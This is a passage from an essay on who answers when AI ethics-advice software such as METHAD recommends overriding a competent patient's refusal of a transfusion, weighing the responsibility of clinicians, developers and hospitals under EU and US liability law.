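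They describe a case that one of them met while working as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth was in hospital for something minor when he began refusing the antiretroviral drugs he had taken all his life. Both the danger to him and the thought of forcing the drugs on him distressed the nurses. He was legally a minor but clearly understood his situation. The ethicist agreed with the team that it is sometimes right to force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially if one dose is enough. But this patient would have to be forced twice a day, indefinitely, and the drugs could do him lasting good only if he cooperated. Once the staff understood this difference, they could explain to his family and their colleagues what they ought to do and why.

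Suppose the nurses had asked a program, and it had recommended respecting the refusal. They could have inferred that autonomy outweighed benefit in this case, and perhaps seen the exact figures. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football team's win by saying it scored more points. A map like METHAD's can show how much weight autonomy received, and a program like MedEthEx can show its rule, but neither can show why autonomy deserves that much weight.

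METHAD's history supports this view. Its early version gave refusals too little weight because its training cases contained too few of them, and a doctor could not give a patient that as a reason. Reasons also help staff with later cases. If the boy later refused a single life-saving injection, staff who had talked to the ethicist would see that their main argument for respecting his earlier refusal no longer applied, but staff who had received only a verdict might not.

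Chatbots give reasons whenever anyone asks, but Byrnes and Robinson argue that these may not be the reasons behind a recommendation. They consider a pairing in which one program makes the recommendation and a language model explains it. They compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to perform one. Doctors do recommend caesareans for the reasons he finds, but those reasons played no part in his decision.

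This is a good objection if the question is how the program reached its output, but the clinician has to explain why she acted. If she reads the chatbot's reasons, checks them against what she knows of the patient and agrees with them, they become her own reasons, as good arguments from books and colleagues often do. However, a chatbot can write an equally fluent case for the opposite conclusion, so a tired doctor may feel convinced without having checked anything. Hospitals would be right to worry about that, but it is a stronger reason to insist on checking than to keep the software out.

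Byrnes and Robinson also see a dilemma about authority. If staff are free to ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so consulting it is pointless. If they have to follow it, nobody can overrule it when it is wrong, even if the cause is only a typing error in the patient's data. Having ethicists check the recommendations would remove the saving that made the software attractive.

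Human ethicists' advice isn't binding either, and clinicians still ask for it. Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist argues back and learns things about the patient in conversation that a form would miss. This is an advantage over METHAD's twenty questions, but a much smaller one over a chatbot, which can ask follow-up questions and dispute the answers. Optional advice can also be useful, because an undecided doctor has no settled opinion for it to merely confirm, and a confident one may reconsider or call a colleague when the software's advice differs from her view.

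They also argue that the more authority a hospital gives the software, the less power its staff have to disregard it, and that this should affect how much responsibility staff bear for carrying out its recommendations. Defenders of the clinician's responsibility should accept this point. If a hospital makes the software's output compulsory, the output is no longer advice, so the claim that advice never removes responsibility no longer applies to it.

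### When there is no ethicist to ask

Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, gathered the reasons for and against such software from 44 papers. Some critics doubted that anyone could reduce moral deliberation to equations. Others thought that software lacks empathy and misses context, or that clinicians who no longer struggle with hard cases will lose the moral sensitivity they gain from them. That loss is a particular problem for the view that clinicians must answer for harm, because a doctor out of practice at moral reasoning will be worse at catching the software's mistakes. Supporters replied that software could reach small hospitals and primary care, and ease some of the strain on relatives who must decide for a patient.

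The review, based on a search run in September 2022, mainly covers scholars' opinions and offers very little evidence of how the software affects patients or doctors. Twenty of the 44 papers were commentaries, and only one of the articles drew on empirical research. Most discussed either METHAD or the patient preference predictor. Benzinger and colleagues were surprised that the papers so rarely discussed how people and machines would work together. In the debate over whether to use ethical engines, accountability came up only occasionally, as one of several worries about opaque software.

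In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024), Benzinger, Epping and colleagues went on to survey 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany about an imaginary preference predictor. Asked about the risks, 146 of the 400 doctors wrote about decisions becoming less human, and 55 about doctors, particularly inexperienced ones, relying on the program too much. One feared that people would assume the program was responsible and stop thinking for themselves. Asked about the benefits, 122 mentioned faster decisions and 88 mentioned more objective ones. Another doctor remarked that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate, which a program that aims for objectivity could easily overlook.

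The doctors had a higher opinion of human ethics support, but even in a country as rich as Germany, not all of them could get it. Of those surveyed, 81.8% worked at clinics that offered ethics counselling, and 91.8% of the rest saw a need for it. The researchers recruited through an online panel, so the figures may not hold for all German hospitals, and the availability of ethics support varies from country to country.

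The most practical reply to Byrnes and Robinson is that a doctor on a night shift in a small hospital may have no ethicist to consult instead of the software. Without the software, she has only her own judgement and perhaps that of a frightened relative. Relatives frequently misjudge what a patient would want, and according to one of the papers in the 2023 review, they often have difficulty separating the patient's preferences from their own.

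The reply works better for preference predictors than for software that weighs values against each other. Relatives make mistakes about what the patient would want, and a predictor might make fewer. That doesn't show that software is better than a doctor at judging how much a refusal should count. A hospital without an ethicist also has a reason to hire one, or to share one by video with other small hospitals. But until that happens, banning software outright would leave the doctor with less help, and she would still have to answer for the decision.

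### Blame without control

The main danger of always holding the person at the controls accountable is what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who normally relied on automation had very little time to work out what was happening. They made serious mistakes, but blaming them can hide how the design of the automation had left them badly placed to take over.

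Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) raise a similar worry about the law in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*. They write that if AI companies simply add a clinician as the final check, clinicians could become "liability sinks". The clinician would draw liability away from people whose earlier decisions, which she could not control, contributed to the harm.

A white paper from Shared CAIRE, a British project on how AI tools affect the clinicians who use them, reports on mock consultations between experienced clinicians and actors. The clinicians had to decide either whether to move a patient with diabetes onto insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. A simulated AI tool took part in one of six ways, which differed in how much information and direction it gave. The researchers then interviewed the clinicians and surveyed the actors. Both groups worried about what would happen when the tool and the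 clinician disagreed, and everyone agreed that the clinician would be liable regardless.

*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports something similar from 40 staff at one NHS trust in the West Midlands. Clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients but relied on tools whose reasoning they could not see. Only six of the 40 were doctors, and many of the others worked in laboratories, so they were mostly not talking about moral advice.

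Neither study shows what a court would decide, but what clinicians expect it to decide can change how they behave. Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians will switch the tools off. A clinician might instead go along with a tool because agreeing seems safer than explaining why she disagreed. The FSMB's policy could encourage this a little, because under it a doctor who follows a recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale, while one who departs from it should document her rationale and be prepared to defend it if the patient does badly.

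Defenders of the clinician's responsibility can accept nearly all of this. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would allow AI in patient care only under what they call meaningful human control. This requires that clinical judgement come first, that nobody force automation on clinicians, that people can trace and understand the tool's outputs, that patients know about its role, and that clinicians keep the authority to decide. The WMA likewise wants doctors to be able to override AI, and opposes making its use a condition of a doctor's licence or reimbursement. On this account, a moral crumple zone appears when a hospital holds people responsible but denies them control, and giving them control is the remedy.

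This is a good answer, but it weakens the original view. If responsibility requires real control, clinicians are fully answerable only where hospitals and developers have provided it, and the WMA's "always" is too strong. Even formal authority may not give clinicians that control, because experiments suggest that they often accept a machine's output uncritically when it confirms their first impression.

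Defenders have a stronger answer for some ethical engines. A doctor using the AI Clinician, the sepsis tool, cannot follow how it worked out a dose. But if an engine advises a transfusion for a patient who has just refused blood, the doctor can tell from the refusal that something is wrong with the advice, without knowing how the software produced it. Advice from other engines is harder to check. A surgeon with a transplant ranking meets the patient at the top of the list and perhaps none of the others, and a doctor with a preference predictor cannot ask an unconscious patient whether the prediction is right. The less a clinician can check, the more she resembles the operator in Elish's crumple zone.

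### The doctor in the refusal case

The view is therefore strongest in the refusal case. The doctor knew that her patient, a competent woman of 45, had refused a transfusion, because she had entered the refusal into the engine herself. She also had control, since nothing forced her to act on the engine's score of 0.6, and she had taken on the care of this patient.

When the patient asks why she received blood, the doctor can't just say that the screen showed "treatment recommended". The doctor could point to the enormous benefit and very small risk, but these don't justify overriding a competent adult who understood that she would probably die without the transfusion and refused it anyway. Nothing else in the case justifies it either. By the FSMB's standard, the doctor may well have fallen below the standard of care even though the patient survived.

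In other versions of the case, the doctor deserves less blame. Suppose she qualified four months ago, the hospital tells staff to follow the engine unless a senior colleague agrees to an exception, and she cannot reach one. She still wrongs the patient by giving the blood and owes her an explanation, but much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the rule. Or suppose the patient arrived unconscious and a preference predictor wrongly estimated that she would want a transfusion. If the doctor had looked for an advance directive and asked the family, she would have good reasons for what she did. She would still have to explain it to the patient afterwards, but she would not be to blame.

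In the original case the doctor is to blame, and a medical board could reasonably discipline her. Disciplining her would not change the engine, which would still give 0.6 the next time a similar competent patient refused blood.

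## The view that the developer must answer

People who think the developer must answer start from the fact that the doctor in the refusal case treated one patient who had refused, while the developer had decided how much weight the engine would give a refusal from any patient in every hospital that bought it. Few of them want to clear the doctor of blame, but they want the company that shaped her decision to share responsibility.

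### Why "we only inform" is a poor excuse

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, object to the way software companies describe their products. Watson for Oncology read a cancer patient's record and ranked the possible treatments. An IBM consultant said that the program made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do. Yet hospitals buy such programs because the software can draw conclusions that clinicians can't. A company that advertises this ability can't reasonably also claim that any competent doctor will notice when the program is wrong.

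Smith and colleagues argue that a company that sets out to influence decisions about patients takes on a duty of care towards them, much as a clinician does. They judge a company that fails in that duty by whether it acted freely and whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the consequences. Nobody forces a company to sell clinical software. It can also foresee that the software will sometimes give harmful advice and that some clinicians will follow it. The company needn't know which advice will be harmful. If nobody can fully predict the system's outputs, the company knows this when it sells the system, and Smith and colleagues call such errors "foreseeably unforeseeable".

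The clinician may be less free than the company. Smith and colleagues imagine a case in which a national health body has endorsed a tool, the hospital has paid for it, the clinician's insurer expects her to use it, and the patient has asked for it. She can still refuse, but refusing would have consequences for her.

Smith and colleagues' main example is a program that researchers built to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The program therefore predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. No hospital used it, but if one had, a doctor relying on it might have sent home a patient who needed intensive care. Both the doctor and the developer should have known better, and Smith and colleagues would hold both responsible. METHAD learned to give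 refusals too little weight in much the same way.

A company might try to shift responsibility to users by warning them to check every output. Smith and colleagues think this removes only some of the company's responsibility, because the company knows that clinicians will miss some errors. When the software is opaque, the warning also puts the clinician at fault whether she follows a bad recommendation or rejects a good one, though she has no way to tell them apart.

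That last point is weaker for the refusal case, because the doctor could tell the advice was wrong. Smith and colleagues accept that a clinician who follows a glaringly dangerous recommendation is responsible for the result. But the company's duty doesn't depend on opacity. Anyone who sells an engine to advise on refusals ought to test it on refusals, even if a careful doctor would have caught the mistake.

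The argument from influence need not extend to people who write medical textbooks, although they also hope to influence doctors. A textbook gives general advice and leaves the reader to apply it, while an engine takes in one patient's details and returns a verdict about her. The argument is harder to apply to a general chatbot. Its developer did not design it to advise on transfusions, so the case against that company has to rely less on what the company intended and more on what it could foresee.

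### Who can see and change the weights

A second argument is that the developer is better able than the clinician to prevent the harm. A clinician who sees a competent patient refuse life-saving treatment twice a year may need many years to suspect that the engine gives refusals too little weight. The developer can test the engine on a hundred invented refusals in an afternoon. METHAD's team found and corrected its flaw before the program had advised on any real patient.

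Some defenders go further and say that only the developer can see and change the weights. This is true of most commercial products but not of METHAD, whose map a hospital could edit. The developer of a language model can't look up a weight for refusals, but it can test the model on them, retrain it and send the correction to every user at once. A hospital that finds the problem can usually only report it or stop using the product.

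### What developers think they are responsible for

Nichol, Halley and colleagues interviewed 40 people between July 2019 and July 2020 for *Not in my AI* (2022). The interviewees worked on predictive software for American health care, mostly at health technology companies. The interviewers asked about harms and regulation but not directly about responsibility, so the developers raised that subject themselves.

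Some developers distanced themselves from harm in ways the researchers sorted into eight types. Four played down the risk. Developers said that the harms were no different in health care from elsewhere, that medicine was worse without the software, that the benefits justified the risks, or that the danger came from the kind of AI other people made. The other four played down the developer's role. Developers said that the clinician makes the decision, that users misuse the product, that preventing harm is somebody else's job, or that regulation will prevent it. One developer compared the software to a cartoon dog that points and leaves the clinician to go and look.

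A product can be better than what it replaced and still have a fault that its developer should have found. Some of these claims may be true, and software may well be safer than a tired doctor's hunch, but that doesn't rule out such a fault.

Another group, which had almost no members in common with the first, accepted some responsibility. One developer said that if the software wrongly flagged a patient who then went through a distressing treatment, the blame "at least partly does lay on our shoulders". Another had worked on software that decides insurance claims. Developers can tune such software to approve more of the valid claims but also some invalid ones, or to do the reverse. This developer said that clients don't really understand the trade-off, so the data scientist has to choose, and expressed a preference for paying claims over denying them. That choice is humane, but one employee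 could build it into the software as a default based on personal preference, and a patient whose claim was denied would never know.

Few of the developers who saw a moral problem described doing anything about it. One had steered colleagues away from models that predicted costs. Several seemed unsure what a single employee could do, and one said that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do".

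These interviews predate today's chatbots, and the sample is too small and self-selected to show how common each attitude is. The developers were also discussing predictions, not moral advice. Still, the interviews support one of Smith and colleagues' proposals, to hold the company responsible as a group. Looking for the one technologist who caused a bad recommendation would usually be hopeless, and many employees sincerely believe that the decision belonged to someone else.

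### Suing the developer in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it much easier to sue a software developer. Under product liability, a producer must compensate people harmed by a defective product, however careful the producer was. Suppose the woman in the refusal case sues the engine's developer under these rules.

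She first has to show that the engine is a product. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software. Its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, specify that software counts as a product whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud, and that AI providers are manufacturers. But information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice had drawn a similar line in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper whose health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

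An engine that calculates a score for a particular patient looks much more like software than like a newspaper column, though a developer could argue that it supplied only information. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university that gave away the code of an engine like METHAD would probably be exempt, but a company that offers a free chatbot as part of its business would not.

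The woman must then prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after its release. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and Smith and colleagues take a similar view of "user beware" notices. Foreseeable use includes some carelessness, such as a machine operator's lapse of attention, and a court might think similarly of a rushed doctor who trusts a score. It is unsettled whether wrong moral advice counts as a lack of safety at all.

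Much of the evidence will be on the developer's computers. Once the woman has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. She might ask for the list of training cases and the test results for refusals. The court must presume that the engine was defective if the developer doesn't comply, if the engine broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her harm if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm.

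A further presumption is meant for complex technology. If the woman would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Courts would judge this against the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, even if the company didn't have it. Covington (2025), a law firm that tracks the national laws, lists nine states that have chosen to keep this defence, including Germany. Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence would be weak here because METHAD's team discovered the same flaw with only 69 cases.

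Blaming the doctor would not help the developer either. When a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the developer still owes the patient the full amount. The developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, although its contract with the hospital may affect who ultimately pays.

The claim is most likely to fail on the requirement of damage. The Directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Under the recitals, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself, and nothing in them suggests that overriding someone's will would be. The woman survived, and the transfusion helped her physically. She may have a claim if she develops depression that a doctor diagnoses, but she probably has none if she is only appalled, unless a court decides that an unwanted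 transfusion is itself a personal injury.

In a contrasting case, a man refuses treatment because nobody has controlled his pain, the engine advises the doctor to accept his refusal, and he dies. His death is plainly covered, so a developer who wanted only to avoid paying compensation would have a reason to make the engine favour treatment, which is the error METHAD started with.

### How much of this is in force

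The 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve more states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public sign of progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. So at least four states had finished by early December, and possibly more, because the Netherlands and Slovakia had also expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. In states that had not finished, a patient would have to rely on older national rules, since a directive doesn't by itself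 bind private companies.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the woman more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, where the injured person must prove that somebody was careless. It would have set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof (Council of the EU, 2024). Fault-based claims can be brought against hospitals as well as developers, and they can cover any harm that national law recognises, which in some countries includes treatment without consent.

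The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying in its work programme that no agreement was foreseeable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce and does not give an injured patient a right to compensation, so it can't replace the withdrawn proposal.

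### Suing the developer in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and the courts have not settled whether software is a product. In a leading case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be one.

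*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) involved software closer to an ethical engine. New Jersey judges used a scoring tool when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and a mother sued its developer after a released man allegedly murdered her son. Another appeals court ruled that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because information, guidance and recommendations are not products. A company would normally sell a hospital engine, whereas a foundation provided the scoring tool. Still, the court's reasoning about recommendations would help a developer of software that gives moral advice.

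In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app after a 14-year-old user killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That distinction would be hard to apply to an ethical engine, because the complaint about its design is that it gives too little weight to refusals. If a court held that the engine was not a product, the patient could still sue the developer for negligence, but she would have to prove that the developer was careless.

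Even where the law treats software as a product, the learned intermediary rule may protect the developer. Under it, most states let the maker of a prescription drug or device warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and chooses the treatment. If courts extended the rule to an ethical engine, the developer might satisfy its duty to warn by telling clinicians that it had tested the engine on very few refusals. The rule applies only to claims about warnings, so it would not excuse a bad design. But it gives a warning far more weight than the European rules do, and it assumes the doctor can use the information.

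The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information. It must support recommendations to health professionals, not to patients or families. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

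The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its reading of these conditions. Software that gives a single recommendation can now escape enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency still doubts that clinicians can review a recommendation properly when they have to decide urgently.

A program like MedEthEx, whose rule anyone can read, would probably be exempt, but an opaque engine that advises on a bleeding patient or a preference predictor that reports to the family probably would not. A developer might argue that moral advice isn't medical at all, but that argument is harder to make if the screen displays "treatment recommended".

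The exemption gives developers a legal reason to insist that the clinician decides, the attitude that Smith and colleagues criticise. To qualify, developers have to show the clinician the basis for the advice. Regulation can also protect developers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. But most medical software reaches the market by easier routes, and patients harmed by it can generally still sue.

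### What developers can say in reply

Developers can object that they cannot foresee every use. A team may build an engine for planned surgery and learn later that a hospital has been using it in the emergency department. It would be unfair to blame the team if it had stated the limits clearly and had no reason to expect the change. But a competent adult who refuses blood for religious reasons is one of the most familiar cases in medical ethics, so a developer who forgot it can't claim it was unforeseeable. The objection is stronger for general chatbots, which people use for almost everything, but their developers can still predict that some doctors will ask about patients who refuse treatment, and can test the answers.

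Users also enter the facts, and developers should not have to answer for false data. But developers choose the questions, and some, like METHAD's on grades of capacity, are easy to answer wrongly. A record of what the user entered would often show whose error it was. In the refusal case, it would show that the doctor entered everything accurately.

The most serious objection is that strict liability could keep useful tools off the market. The BDI's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), a statement from Germany's main industry federation, calls extending it to software problematic. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough led two of its three American manufacturers to withdraw, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Congress created a compensation fund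 to protect the supply. An ethical engine would earn far less than a vaccine, and a small developer might well give up after one large claim.

Supporters of liability reply that leaving the developer out also has drawbacks. Like Lawton and colleagues, Smith and colleagues expect clinicians to stop using the software if they carry all the responsibility. According to the recitals to the Directive, clearer rules will encourage people to adopt new technology. There is little evidence yet for either prediction. Smith and colleagues also suggest that companies and health-care providers could pool the risk through insurance, which would spread the cost of a rare large claim.

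The harm from losing a product depends on what the product would have done. A vaccine saves lives that nothing else would save. An engine whose developer can't afford to test it on refusals or insure it may not be much of a loss to a hospital whose staff can ask the patient what she wants. A good preference predictor would be a greater loss, because an unconscious patient can't be asked and relatives often guess wrong.

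In the refusal case, the developer deserves blame along with the doctor because it sold an engine for such cases without finding a flaw that a modest test would have revealed. But because the woman survived in good health, the developer might owe her nothing under the European rules written with software in mind.

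## The view that the hospital should answer first

On a third view, the hospital should explain what happened and pay any compensation, then recover what it can from the developer or the doctor. The woman in the refusal case knows which hospital gave her the blood, but she may never learn who built the engine, or even that her doctor consulted one. Supporters of this view think that knowing the hospital should be enough for her to get an explanation and compensation. The view is mainly about accountability and liability, so they can accept that someone else deserves more of the blame.

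### Why the patient should start there

The hospital chose the engine and could have asked the developer how it performed on refusals before paying for it. The hospital also decided when staff would use the engine. If it had told them to consult the engine only about patients who cannot speak for themselves, they would not have used it for this patient. The doctor had no power to give that instruction, and the developer may not have known that it was needed.

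Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, make a similar point about chatbots. Ethical guidance often relies on informed users to interpret a chatbot's output and challenge it when necessary, which may be unrealistic on a busy ward. They conclude that the institution must organise responsibility rather than leave it to each person's vigilance. They present no new data, but their argument fits what clinicians say about their working conditions.

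A hospital can also spread the cost of compensation. Suppose an engine leads to harm in one consultation in 20,000, and the average compensation is €100,000. That comes to €5 a consultation, which a hospital can budget for or insure against. Doctors often have insurance too, so being able to spread the cost isn't enough to single out the hospital. But the hospital can also reduce the number of claims by changing the engine or the rules for using it.

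Many legal systems already make hospitals pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness. Under this view, a hospital would also pay when its software contributed to the harm, even if nobody could show that any particular person was careless.

### The joint opinion from Portugal, Spain and Italy

Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics set out a version of this view in *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (May 2026). Their advisory opinion does not bind courts. They want to avoid both a gap in which nobody is liable and so much liability that doctors give up useful tools.

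They begin with the standard of care, because a court can't decide whether a doctor fell short without knowing whether she should have used AI. They distinguish AI integration, where good care includes AI tools in at least some services, from AI acceptance, where doctors may use the tools but care remains human-driven. If full integration extended to ethical engines, a doctor who respected a competent patient's refusal of treatment might have to explain why she hadn't asked the software first.

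The committees then describe three models of liability:

- In the **reliance model**, doctors are not liable for relying on trustworthy AI. They can use the tools to the full, but may trust them too much.
- In the **deviance model**, doctors are fully liable for every decision, including a decision to rely on AI. They may then leave good tools unused.
- In the **neutral model**, nobody has to prove fault, and a fund that developers support pays the patient.

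The first two models give bad results in the refusal case if they are applied strictly. The reliance model would excuse the doctor who followed the score of 0.6, if the engine counted as trustworthy. The deviance model would make her fully liable even if she were newly qualified and the hospital had told her to follow the engine. The committees expect countries to mix the models. They suggest softening reliance with a duty to step in when the output is plainly wrong. That duty would apply if the engine recommended transfusing a patient who had just refused blood. They would soften deviance by recognising that manufacturers and hospitals share responsibility, especially for design faults.

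The committees also want to replace the "human in the loop", who may just approve outputs, with a "human in the reasoning", who has enough information to challenge them. If a tool is certified as highly accurate but gives only a diagnosis, a doctor has a strong incentive to agree with it every time, because she can't pass the cost to the manufacturer if she departs from it and turns out to be wrong. If the tool shows its reasoning, the committees think it is fair to hold her responsible for missing an error, just as if a colleague had given the opinion.

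The committees mainly recommend that the hospital be liable by default in civil law. Depending on the country, this could mean strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, or presumed liability. It would cover, at least at first sight, all harm that depended on how the hospital's AI system worked. The hospital could then claim against the manufacturer, and against the clinician only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Insurance would support the arrangement, and patients of self-employed doctors would need equivalent protection. The committees argue mainly that hospitals should bear their own business risks, and that patients benefit if fear of litigation doesn't stop doctors using AI. The second argument suits diagnostic software better than ethical engines, whose benefit to patients nobody has yet shown.

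In the refusal case, the hospital would compensate the woman if the law counted an unwanted transfusion as harm. But the doctor had entered the refusal herself, so the hospital could plausibly accuse her of gross negligence and try to recover the money from her.

The committees leave several questions open, including when uncritical reliance on AI should be a crime. They propose a "liability sandbox", in which policymakers, regulators, developers and clinicians would test liability rules in a controlled setting before a country adopted them. The name comes from the regulatory sandboxes in the EU's AI Act, which let companies try out AI systems under supervision. The opinion gives little detail about how the liability sandbox would work. A patient injured during a trial would need to know which rule applied to her, so it would be easiest to start with past or invented cases and compare who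 paid under each rule. But that would not show whether the rules changed how doctors behaved, which the committees most need to find out.

### What the contract leaves the hospital

A hospital that pays first may be unable to recover the money from the developer because of their contract. Software contracts commonly contain three kinds of protection for the seller. A disclaimer may specify that the software only informs, that clinicians must check every output and that the seller doesn't guarantee the results. A cap limits the seller's liability to the customer, often to about a year's fees. An indemnity requires the hospital to reimburse the seller for claims that patients bring against the seller.

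Take the man whose doctor accepted a refusal that came from uncontrolled pain, and suppose his family is entitled to €200,000 for his death. If the hospital pays and the contract caps the developer's liability at €30,000, the hospital loses at least €170,000. If the family sues the developer instead, the EU's Product Liability Directive prevents the developer from using the cap to reduce what it owes them. But if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer could pay the family and then recover the money from the hospital. National law may refuse to enforce some of these terms, especially after serious carelessness.

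In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda objected in the medical journal *JAMA* that "hold harmless" clauses protected sellers of health records software even when their products contributed to harm. Sellers justified the clauses by pointing out that a trained clinician stood between the software and the patient.

The committees in Portugal, Spain and Italy want hospitals to keep the right to claim against manufacturers, but don't discuss contract terms that would remove it. A large hospital group can bargain for better terms, such as an indemnity from the developer for faults in the engine's weights. A small hospital usually has to accept the standard contract, and a doctor who opens a chatbot account can't negotiate. Institutional liability therefore works much better if the law limits terms that remove the right to claim.

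### A charter that names an owner for each failure

Settling who is responsible before anyone comes to harm would be better still. In *Accountability for large language models in health care* (*Bulletin of the World Health Organization*), Mourão and Juliasse (2026) propose that hospitals write an accountability charter for each clinical use of a language model. They start with a chatbot that gives a patient bad advice about how urgently he needs care. Everyone involved has a plausible excuse, since the clinician didn't write the advice, the hospital had approved the chatbot for something less risky, and the seller disclaims clinical liability.

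Under their standard of "earned delegation", software should influence care only if the evidence for it matches the risk, clinicians have the time and authority to overrule it, and someone has already accepted responsibility for each foreseeable failure. They think the evidence for most uses is too thin. One review they cite found 4,609 clinical studies of language models, but only 19 were prospective randomised trials using real patient data. In another study, language models working alone identified the right medical condition 94.9% of the time, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of responses. A hospital therefore needs to test the software together with the people who will use it.

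The charter lists the intended and excluded uses, the level of risk, the evidence, the people responsible, human oversight, checks on how different groups of patients fare, the records to keep and the conditions for withdrawing the software. In Mourão and Juliasse's example of a triage chatbot, the hospital first runs the software in the background without using its advice. A safety officer at the seller answers for the model's performance, the deputy medical director for approving it, and the head of emergency services for its daily use. The hospital must suspend the chatbot if it underestimates urgency too often in two consecutive monthly reviews, or after a single very serious case.

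The same method could produce a charter for the engine in the refusal case. This draft is an illustration and goes beyond their proposal.

| Failure | Owner | Safeguard | Reason to suspend the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine does not weigh values as its developer describes | Developer's safety officer | Publish results for invented refusals, for each version | Any unexplained difference |
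| The engine works as described, but the value weighting is wrong | Hospital's medical director, advised by the ethics committee | Approve the weighting in writing after testing 100 refusals by competent adults | One recommendation to override such a refusal |
| An update changes the advice | Developer's safety officer | Contract requires notice, and the hospital repeats its tests | Any unannounced change |
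| Staff use the engine for excluded patients | Head of department | The program asks about excluded uses before it gives advice | Repeated use outside the limits |
| Someone enters the wrong facts | Clinician in charge of the patient | A colleague checks any doubt about a refusing patient's capacity | A pattern of similar errors |
| Staff approve advice without thinking | Head of department | Allow time to decide, and track how often staff disagree | Staff almost never disagree |
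| Nobody explains a harmful decision to the patient | Medical director | Keep the inputs, advice and reasons, and name a contact | Missing records |

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the software weights values wrongly. The developer set the weights, but a hospital that approves an engine adopts its priorities as a policy for its own patients. The draft therefore separates software that fails to do what its developer intended from software that works as intended but has bad priorities. The early version of METHAD is in the first group, because its team never meant it to favour treating people who had refused. The hospital's own test of 100 refusals would probably have caught this flaw too.

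A hospital can also count how often a triage chatbot underestimates urgency, but not how often a moral advice engine is wrong about futile treatment, because there is no agreed answer to check against. On such questions, the charter can only record which position the hospital approved and who approved it, which at least gives a family someone to question.

Mourão and Juliasse acknowledge that no hospital has tested the charter, that they developed it without patients or frontline staff from poorer countries, and that they have not worked out its cost.

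### What the law already requires of deployers

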